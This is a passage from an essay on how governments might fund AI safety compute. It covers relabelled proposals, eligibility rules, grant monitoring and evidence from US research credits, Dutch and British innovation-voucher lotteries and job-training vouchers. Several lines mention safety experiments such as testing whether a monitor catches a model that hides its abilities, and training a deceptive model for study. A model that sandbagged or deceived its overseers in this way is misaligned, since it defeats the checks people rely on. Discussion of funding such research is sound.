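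The technologies and medical treatments that came out of this effort helped win the war and later changed civilian life. Gross and Sampat add that the office laid the foundation for postwar US innovation policy, although the government had by then dissolved it. This effect lasted much longer than the one Myers found at NIH, but it concerns the whole research system, so it does not show whether individual scientists kept working on their wartime subjects.

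Gross and Sampat think that parts of the wartime model are still useful, especially in a crisis, but warn against applying it too widely. A safety funder would lack several of its advantages. Scientists already had a strong reason to join the war effort, and the armed forces could say what they needed and use the results. AI safety researchers disagree about which dangers are most pressing, and many of the people a funder would want to recruit can earn more at AI companies. A grant of GPU hours also doesn't cover a university's overheads or give it a reason to release anyone from teaching.

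### When only the description changes

None of these studies measured relabelling directly, although it may explain part of what they found. Mancuso and Broström accept that some applicants may have proposed work that was already under way. They expect this to happen less in themed calls than in open ones, where researchers can more easily fit an application to what they are already doing. But they suggest that the Swedish panels may have favoured projects already under way. If so, winners could have finished those projects soon after the award and started other work, which would help explain why they moved no closer to the topic than losers did.

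A funder could look for relabelling by comparing applicants' proposals with what they published before and after the call. Suppose an applicant's earlier papers score 20 out of 100 for similarity to the call, the application scores 70 and the later papers score 22. The applicant has then changed how they describe their research without changing the research itself. If the later papers score 50, the applicant did change direction, though less than promised. Researchers may also borrow the funder's vocabulary in their papers, so someone would have to read a sample to check what the teams did.

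The UK's open access call would allow a fair comparison of winners and losers in any tier where a lottery decides who gets compute. If the winners' later papers are no closer to the six priority areas than the losers', the compute itself did not change what the winners studied. UKRI would also need to follow people who never applied, because the call may have changed what both winners and losers studied.

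Papers often differ from the grants behind them for better reasons than relabelling. In *Cross-category spillovers in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2023) compared the research categories of NIH grants with those of the resulting papers and found that 58% of the papers had at least one category that would not be expected from the grant. Papers from targeted calls were slightly more likely to have an unexpected category. The published version, *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024), covers more than 1.2 million papers. Some of these departures are the unplanned discoveries that Polanyi thought nobody could steer, and a funder that penalised every departure from the plan would discourage them too.

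Relabelling does not always waste compute. A team may have a sound plan for testing how models resist attack but lack the chips to carry it out. If it presents the plan as research on agent security and wins a grant, the experiment goes ahead only because of that grant, so additionality is high even though nobody changed direction. The funder loses most when a team relabels work it could have done without the grant.

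### What counts as safety

Every scheme for allocating safety compute has eligibility rules, and researchers relabel their work to meet them. Even a voucher scheme that lets researchers choose their own topics requires the government to define safety, because officials must decide whether each project counts as safety research. In a directed call, officials must also decide whether the project belongs to the favoured topic.

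A strict definition, like the Center for AI Safety's rule for its cluster, may exclude useful work that also improves models in general, while a broad one would admit that work along with many projects that mainly advance capability.

A narrow topic can be easier to enforce than a broad one. Reviewers may argue at length about whether a project is "safety research", but they can usually recognise a test of whether a monitor catches a model that hides its abilities. A directed call for that one experiment would give researchers less room to relabel other work than a general safety voucher would, but the funder would have to rely more on its own judgement of which experiment matters.

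A funder may not avoid such arguments by supporting projects that promise to raise scores on a recognised safety test, because scores on some safety tests rise with general ability. On a test of whether a model answers difficult questions truthfully, for example, a larger model may score better simply because it has learned more facts. A team could then report progress on safety after only training a stronger model.

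The funder can guard against this by running the test on many existing models and checking whether scores rise with general ability. If they do, it should count only improvement beyond the average for models of the same ability. For example, if models of a certain ability average 60 on the test, a team that trains a model of that ability and scores 70 gets credit for ten points. A team that scores 70 with a stronger model gets no credit if models of that ability average 72. However, some general improvements do make models safer, and the funder would give no credit for those.

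### When safety research also advances capability

Gan models how one company should divide its compute between capability, safety and customers. The model does not cover public grants, but it gives a sense of how much capability spillover can matter. In it, a regulator sets the split to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI, but must limit both the services that customers give up and the delay to each advance in capability.

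In one part of the paper, Gan asks what happens if the regulator has to fix the split before anyone knows how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in, for example, how productive safety research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models and whether it also advances capability. The regulator considers only splits that stay within the limits in all 13 cases. For each of these splits, it finds the largest shortfall compared with what a fully informed regulator would have achieved, then chooses the split for which that shortfall is smallest.

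In the ten cases without spillover, this fixed rule does almost as well as the informed choice. With the paper's main limit on lost services, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher. With spillover, the difference reaches 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that becomes free when capability research ends.

The reason is that if safety work also speeds up capability research (spillover), a given amount of it causes less delay and takes less from customers. A regulator who knew this could choose more safety research than one who had to plan for every case. Finding out whether spillover exists would close the whole 5.9-point gap, but finding out whether safety research is productive would not change it.

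These figures come from a scenario with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so they are not forecasts. The model leaves out applicants, competing safety topics and relabelling. It also counts faster capability progress partly as a benefit, because customers get better models sooner, but a public safety funder might see it as a drawback.

The comparison still suggests that grant reviewers, who usually try to predict how much a project will achieve, could also predict how useful its results would be to someone who wanted a more capable model and did not care about safety. The funder could check these predictions a few years later. If this usefulness varied widely between safety topics, the funder would have a better basis for choosing among them than a general belief that safety research is good.

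### Checking how researchers use their hours

Gan's regulator can see how the company uses its compute. A public funder sees much less, and each way of checking has different gaps.

| Check | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written reports | What the team says it did, including failures | Relabelled work, because the team chooses the words |
| Usage logs | How many chips ran, when and for how long | The purpose of the work |
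| Open publication | Methods and results that other researchers can test | Work that failed or that nobody wrote up |
| Staged release of hours | Whether early results justify the rest of the award | Changes of direction after the last stage |

Usage logs are hard to fake and can reveal a serious mismatch between the work a team proposed and the work it did. Suppose a team receives 100,000 GPU hours to run thousands of short tests on an open model. If the log shows 64 chips running together for 60 days, the team has used 92,160 hours on what looks much more like a single training run. The funder would have good reason to ask about it, though the team may have trained a deceptive model for a legitimate experiment.

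The log is not enough to answer that question. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that separating safety research from capability research is harder. Companies struggle to separate the two even in their own staff's work. Anthropic used best-effort labels to estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. The company plans its compute as a single pool rather than by task.

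Open publication lets specialists judge what the work was actually about, but only after the team has used its compute hours. It also makes any capability gains available to everyone. A funder could let teams withhold dangerous details from publication but require them to show those details privately to a reviewer.

Staged release is the only one of the four that limits the loss in advance. The funder could give the team 10,000 of its 100,000 hours and review the first results and the code before releasing the other 90,000. If the team had relabelled unrelated work, the funder would lose a tenth of the award. A careful review, at the $2,000 assumed earlier, would cost less than 1% of the remaining hours' value.

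Funding projects in stages also causes delays, which could be harmful in AI safety. In Gan's model, early safety research is especially valuable because what researchers learn reduces every later risk. A team that waits two months for a decision may lose its engineer. Before the project starts, the funder could agree with the team on the evidence it wants and promise a decision within a week.

Carefully reviewing every small award, even once, costs too much. A funder with 600 vouchers of $25,000 could check 60 of them at random for $120,000, or 0.8% of their total value. Someone who misused a voucher would have only a one in ten chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to be severe, such as losing access to public compute for several years. Mancuso and Broström would relax the checks further, because they argue that a call for proposals has most of its effect before anyone receives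 a grant. That is reasonable for a voucher, but much riskier for a million GPU hours that another team could have used.

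## What voucher schemes have achieved

Evidence on how safety vouchers might work has to come from other schemes. The closest is the credit US researchers receive for scientific computing. Vouchers that help small firms buy research or unemployed people buy training are less similar, but economists have measured their effects far better, partly because officials sometimes awarded them by lottery.

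### Computing credits for US researchers

In November 2016, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a pilot that gave medical researchers credit to spend with commercial cloud companies. NIH (2016) offered up to $6 million in credits, with individual amounts of up to $50,000 or more, and planned three rounds of applications before summer 2017. At $50,000 each, the full $6 million would cover 120 laboratories.

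According to NIH's *Need cloud for your research?*, a flyer for laboratories, the application was one page long and the review was quicker than usual. Winners could choose among NIH-vetted cloud companies. Only researchers who already had NIH funding were eligible for the pilot, so a light check was less risky because reviewers had judged their work before. A safety funder could copy this by offering credits to anyone who holds a safety grant, though that would exclude the newcomers a small field needs.

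The $6 million was a ceiling, so it doesn't measure how much credit the laboratories spent or what they discovered with it. Spending is also an imperfect measure of research. The Computing Community Consortium, a US body that promotes computing research, warns that researchers can easily use up their credits by accident if they choose the wrong settings. A team that left 64 chips running from Friday evening until Monday morning would waste about 3,840 GPU hours. At $2.50 an hour, that is $9,600, or 38% of a $25,000 voucher. An automatic spending limit would prevent most such losses.

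ACCESS, the US academic supercomputing programme, gives researchers credits that they can exchange for time on particular machines when they are ready, without having to name the machines in advance. One credit is worth roughly an hour on a single processor core or a gigabyte of storage, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, and a GPU hour requires more. Researchers receive half their credits at the start and half later.

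ACCESS's *Use credits* sets out four levels of award. The first three go up to 400,000, 1.5 million and 3 million credits, and the fourth is not awarded in credits. If a GPU hour cost 50 credits, the lowest level would buy up to 8,000 GPU hours, a little less than a Gateway award in the UK. According to Jetstream2, a research cloud that accepts the credits, ACCESS can make awards below 3 million credits without sending them to its allocations committee. UCF Research Cyberinfrastructure, a university computing service in Florida, tells its researchers to expect a one-page proposal at the second level, up to three pages at the third and up to ten at the fourth.

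Each machine's operators decide which projects to admit and can change the exchange rate. If one machine is overloaded, its operators can charge more credits per hour, which gives users a reason to try another. This is closer to Hayek's price system than a fixed number of hours on one supercomputer is, though here too only the equipment has a price.

Zwicky Transient Facility's *ACCESS allocation management* describes one user's exchange of credits for computing time. The team, which surveys the night sky, asked for 5,000 GPU hours on a machine called Expanse to analyse about 56 million records of how stars change in brightness. At a quarter of a second per record, the analysis would take about 3,900 hours, and the team wanted a margin because some parts of the sky needed more memory. According to these notes, researchers can always turn unused time back into credits, but ACCESS prefers not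 to exchange very large amounts at once.

These rules make credits less likely to go to waste, but they don't show how many credits researchers leave unspent. ACCESS would need to count unused machine time as well as unexchanged credits, because a researcher who exchanges every credit in the first week may still use very little of the machine time.

Easy access also doesn't guarantee a wide mix of users. Most users of US national machines have in the past come from research-intensive universities, though the lower ACCESS levels are open to junior people. ACCESS's *For Grad Students* recommends the first level for graduate students' own projects and the second for holders of some national fellowships. AI safety has many beginners, so this approach would suit it better than the stricter rules of the UK's open access call.

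A safety scheme could adopt the exchange and let credits also buy access to closed models. A researcher could then use some credits to study the internals of an open model on a public machine and spend the rest on testing a company's closed model. The funder would have to pay the company in cash, so it would need to limit how many credits researchers could exchange this way.

To find out whether credits lead to research that would not otherwise happen, a funder has to compare recipients with similar applicants who did not receive them. Innovation vouchers provide that comparison.

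### Two lotteries for small firms

In September 2004 the Dutch government offered small and medium-sized firms 100 vouchers, each worth up to €7,500, to commission research from a university or another public institute. It received 1,044 applications on the first day and chose the winners by lottery, so winners and losers can be compared fairly.

Firms could choose almost any topic. They did not have to describe a research question when they applied, and the ministry estimated that the paperwork took half an hour. This approach kept costs low and gave the ministry a better idea of what firms wanted to know, but it meant giving up any chance to favour projects of wider social value.

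*Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?* (Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg, 2006) draws on interviews with 71 voucher winners and 242 losers. In the three months that winners had to place an order, 62 of them (87%) commissioned research, compared with 20 losers (8%). Of every ten vouchers, roughly eight paid for a project that would not otherwise have gone ahead, one paid for a project the firm would have commissioned anyway, and one went unused. About a tenth of the winners who placed an order had brought forward a project they already planned for later.

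Many firms sized their projects to match the voucher. Of the winners' projects whose value Cornet and colleagues knew, 72% were valued at exactly €7,500, and about three-quarters of the projects cost the firm nothing. Almost a third of the firms that rated their projects were unhappy with the value for money, even though most had paid nothing. The study did not measure the value of the research, so some of the additional projects may have achieved very little.

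In 2009 and 2010, the British Creative Credits scheme awarded 150 credits of £4,000 by lot to small firms around Manchester, to spend on services such as web design and marketing from a supplier they had not used before. Each winner had to add at least £1,000. Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues (2015) found in *Assessing an experimental approach to industrial policy evaluation* that 96% of the winners went ahead with their projects within five months, compared with 12% of 301 losing firms.

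| Scheme | Value of voucher | Used for additional work | Used for work that would have happened anyway | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2004 | €7,500 | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Netherlands, 2005 | €7,500 | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| Creative Credits, 2009–10 | £4,000 | 84% | 12% | 4% |

The 2005 figures come from *De effectiviteit van de innovatievoucher 2004 en 2005* (Cornet, van der Steeg and Vroomen, 2007), which compared 101 winners and 150 losers from two later Dutch rounds. Additionality may have been lower than in the first round because that round attracted the firms that had most to gain, but the surveys were too small and incomplete to be sure.

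All these figures probably overstate what the vouchers achieved, because "additional" means only that the project would not have happened within a few months. Bakhshi and colleagues used interviews to study 25 of the British projects, and only a minority of firms said that theirs would never have happened without the credit. Others would have waited until they had saved enough money.

The Dutch surveys probably also missed many firms that did nothing with their vouchers, since firms with a finished project had more to talk about. *Innovatievouchers zorgen structureel voor meer innovatieactiviteiten* (Lemmers, Roelandt and colleagues, 2019) used official records instead of interviews and found that about 30% of winners in the 2004 and 2005 rounds never redeemed their voucher. Most of the unredeemed vouchers were from 2005. At most about 70% of vouchers can therefore have paid for additional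 work.

### Whether the effects lasted

The early follow-ups were discouraging. The winners of the first Dutch lottery commissioned no more research than the losers over the next year and a half. Cornet and colleagues found tentative signs that winners had improved their production processes more often, but no clear effect on new products, and half the winners had not answered the survey.

In Manchester, 72% of firms that won a voucher had introduced a new or improved product or service six months after the projects ended, compared with 56% of unsuccessful applicants. By 12 months the figures were 71% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance, and an earlier difference in sales growth had also faded. Most of the firms interviewed had stopped working with their new supplier once the money ran out. Some firms wanted more help finding and managing a supplier, while suppliers complained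 about clients who needed too much guidance. The recession also made it harder for firms to use what they had bought.

The longest study had much more positive results. Lemmers and colleagues followed 3,617 Dutch applicants, including 638 winners, for up to 12 years. More than seven years after the draw, winners were four percentage points more likely to be in business. They employed 12% more people and spent 12% more hours on research and development. The study found no clear effect on turnover or productivity.

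*The long-term impact of Dutch innovation vouchers* (Roelandt and van der Wiel, 2020) explains that the voucher gave most firms their first contact with suppliers of new technology, which changed their business strategy. The 2004 interviews only partly fit this account. More than half the firms had never commissioned research from a public institute, but 270 of the 313 had been in contact with one.

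The effect on jobs is also surprisingly large for a €7,500 voucher that many winners never used. It was already 10% within two years, or about two extra jobs at the average applicant. Chance may explain part of it, and the Innovation Growth Lab, which promotes experiments in innovation policy, advises caution in its summary because some firms closed during the study. Roelandt and van der Wiel work for the ministry responsible for the vouchers, although the lottery left them less room to choose a flattering comparison. A follow-up of later British vouchers worth up to £5,000 may show whether the result holds elsewhere. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The effectiveness of public support for high-potential businesses*, lists an end date of October 2025.

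### What the lotteries suggest about compute

Compute vouchers would probably lead to additional experiments. The Dutch firms that had never commissioned research most often gave its price as the reason, and most academic AI researchers similarly have no budget for renting cloud machines. Vouchers should lead to fewer additional experiments among researchers whose grants already include money for computing, so a voucher office could ask applicants about this and check a few answers.

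If the 600 safety vouchers of $25,000 described earlier had the same results as the Dutch vouchers of 2005, the government would spend $9.75 million on additional work and $3 million on work that would have happened anyway, and $2.25 million would go unspent. A government that expected this could issue about 700 vouchers on the same $15 million budget. If every holder then spent the full amount, the extra $2.5 million could come from the $5 million set aside for larger experiments.

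A voucher that only makes a project happen sooner is a small gain for a firm that wants a website, but it could be a large one in AI safety, where timing matters more. An evaluation of compute vouchers should therefore record how much sooner each experiment took place, and should not treat every project that would otherwise have happened later as a failure of additionality.

The Dutch projects that cost exactly €7,500 also show how the size of a voucher can shape the work. A researcher with 10,000 GPU hours will tend to design a 10,000-hour experiment, whether or not the question needs one. The Dutch government let up to ten firms combine their vouchers, and in March 2005 it set aside 100 of its 400 vouchers for such groups. Ten compute vouchers of 10,000 hours each, combined in the same way, would cover a 100,000-hour experiment. Cornet and colleagues left the combined vouchers out of their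 second study because collecting the data was too complex, so that study doesn't show how well pooling worked.

### Three degrees of guidance in job training

The innovation lotteries compared a voucher with no voucher. To learn whether people choose better with advice, a study has to give everyone a voucher and vary the advice. The US government did this with individual training accounts, which help pay for courses for people who have lost their jobs or want better ones. Between 2001 and 2004, it assigned 7,920 people at eight sites to one of three versions of the scheme, and followed them for six to eight years (U.S. Department of Labor, 2012).

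| | Structured Choice | Guided Choice | Maximum Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of award | Tailored to the person, with a high ceiling | Fixed | Fixed |
| Counselling | Required, most intensive | Required, moderate | Optional |
| Counsellor can refuse a course | Yes | No | No |
| Completed a programme | 62% | 58% | 64% |
| Earnings per quarter in the final two years | About $7,200 | Over $500 less | Not clearly different from either |

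People under Structured Choice earned the most, but this is not clear evidence for direction, because the counsellors rarely directed anyone. They mostly approved the courses people wanted and gave them about $1,800 more to pay for them. The counsellors thought people would be less committed to a course they had not chosen, and did not trust their own information about which jobs would pay well. Some also felt they knew too little about specialised fields to overrule anyone.

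The U.S. Department of Labor therefore attributes the higher earnings mainly to the larger awards, though it can't rule out some effect from the extra counselling. About a third of the Structured Choice group later worked in an occupation they had trained for, compared with about a quarter of the others. More money may have let them take courses that the fixed award did not cover. The department estimates a net benefit to society of $46,600 per person compared with Guided Choice, but this assumes that the difference in earnings lasts until retirement.

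Free choice did no measurable harm. People in the Maximum Choice group were no more likely than the others to train for low-paid work, and they were more likely to take up an account (66%, compared with 59% of the Guided Choice group). Most of that gap arose because fewer people in the Guided Choice group came to the first meeting, so the prospect of compulsory counselling probably deterred more people than the counselling itself. Only 4% of the Maximum Choice group asked for advice when it was optional.

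The choice was never completely free, however, because everyone had to pick a course from a state-approved list. Participants had also received about five hours of counselling on average before joining the experiment. The results show that a second round of compulsory advice added little for people with a fixed award, but the experiment did not test how people would choose with no advice at all.

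### Germany's switch to vouchers

Germany made a larger change in 2003. Until then, caseworkers at employment offices assigned unemployed people to training courses. Under the new system, the caseworker set the aim of the training and its limits on cost and time, and the person used a voucher to choose an approved course. Caseworkers could no longer recommend a particular provider.

At the same time, the government told caseworkers to be stricter about who received training. Rinne, Uhlendorff and Zhao (2008), in *Vouchers and Caseworkers in Public Training Programs*, tried to separate the two changes by estimating how much of the difference between the old and new systems came from a different mix of participants and how much from the vouchers. The reform as a whole had a slightly positive effect. The vouchers raised participants' chances of employment and their earnings, while stricter selection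 had no effect or a slightly negative one.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery, because anything else that changed in 2003 could be mistaken for an effect of the vouchers. Shorter courses, for instance, let people return to work sooner, which makes a scheme look better in its first year or two. Rinne and colleagues studied only people who took a course, so their results leave out anyone who never used their voucher.

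The finding on selection is still a useful warning for compute funders. People with the best prospects may find work without training, so choosing them does little to increase the benefit of a course. Similarly, a panel that gives compute to the researchers with the strongest records may choose people who would have got it elsewhere. Reviewers would do better to ask how much the compute would change what an applicant can do.

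### Who gains from a good choice

Trainees have a strong reason to choose well, because most of the benefit is their own. In the US experiment, Structured Choice produced an estimated gain to society of $46,600, of which about $41,000, or 88%, went to the trainee. In AI safety, most of the benefit goes to people other than the researcher, whose career may gain as much from a less useful topic.

The training results therefore support letting safety researchers choose how they work more than letting them choose their topics. A researcher gains personally from picking a reliable cloud provider, suitable chips and a sensible experimental design, just as a trainee gains from picking a good course, so the researcher's interests largely match the public's in these choices. Their interests can differ on the choice of topic, and the success of training vouchers provides little evidence about that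 choice. The German system fits this distinction quite well, since an official set the aim and the voucher holder chose how to pursue it. A compute funder could likewise name a broad problem, such as detecting deception, and leave the rest to the researcher.

The US experiment also suggests that directing people is harder than announcing a policy of doing so. A programme officer who has to tell a specialist to study something else will have the same doubts as the counsellors, and information about AI goes out of date even faster than information about jobs. Officers may simply approve whatever researchers propose. A funder that wants to direct research should probably write that direction into its published rules, so that it doesn't depend on staff being willing to overrule researchers in person.

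A guided voucher requires less work from staff. The adviser could tell a researcher that three other groups are already running the same experiment, or that the code will waste half the hours. Compulsory advice would put some people off, but few might ask for it if it were optional. The scheme could instead offer a small bonus, such as 1,000 extra GPU hours, to anyone who discusses their plan with an adviser before starting.

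A government could test this by randomly dividing 600 voucher holders into three groups: one with no adviser, one with the bonus for taking advice, and one with compulsory advice. To avoid the problem with the US experiment, every group would have to receive the extra hours, with conditions attached only in the second. With 200 people in each group, a gap of ten percentage points in the share who finished their experiments would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. Judging the value of the results would be harder, because safety research has no common measure like earnings. Specialists would have to rate the finished work without knowing which group it came from.
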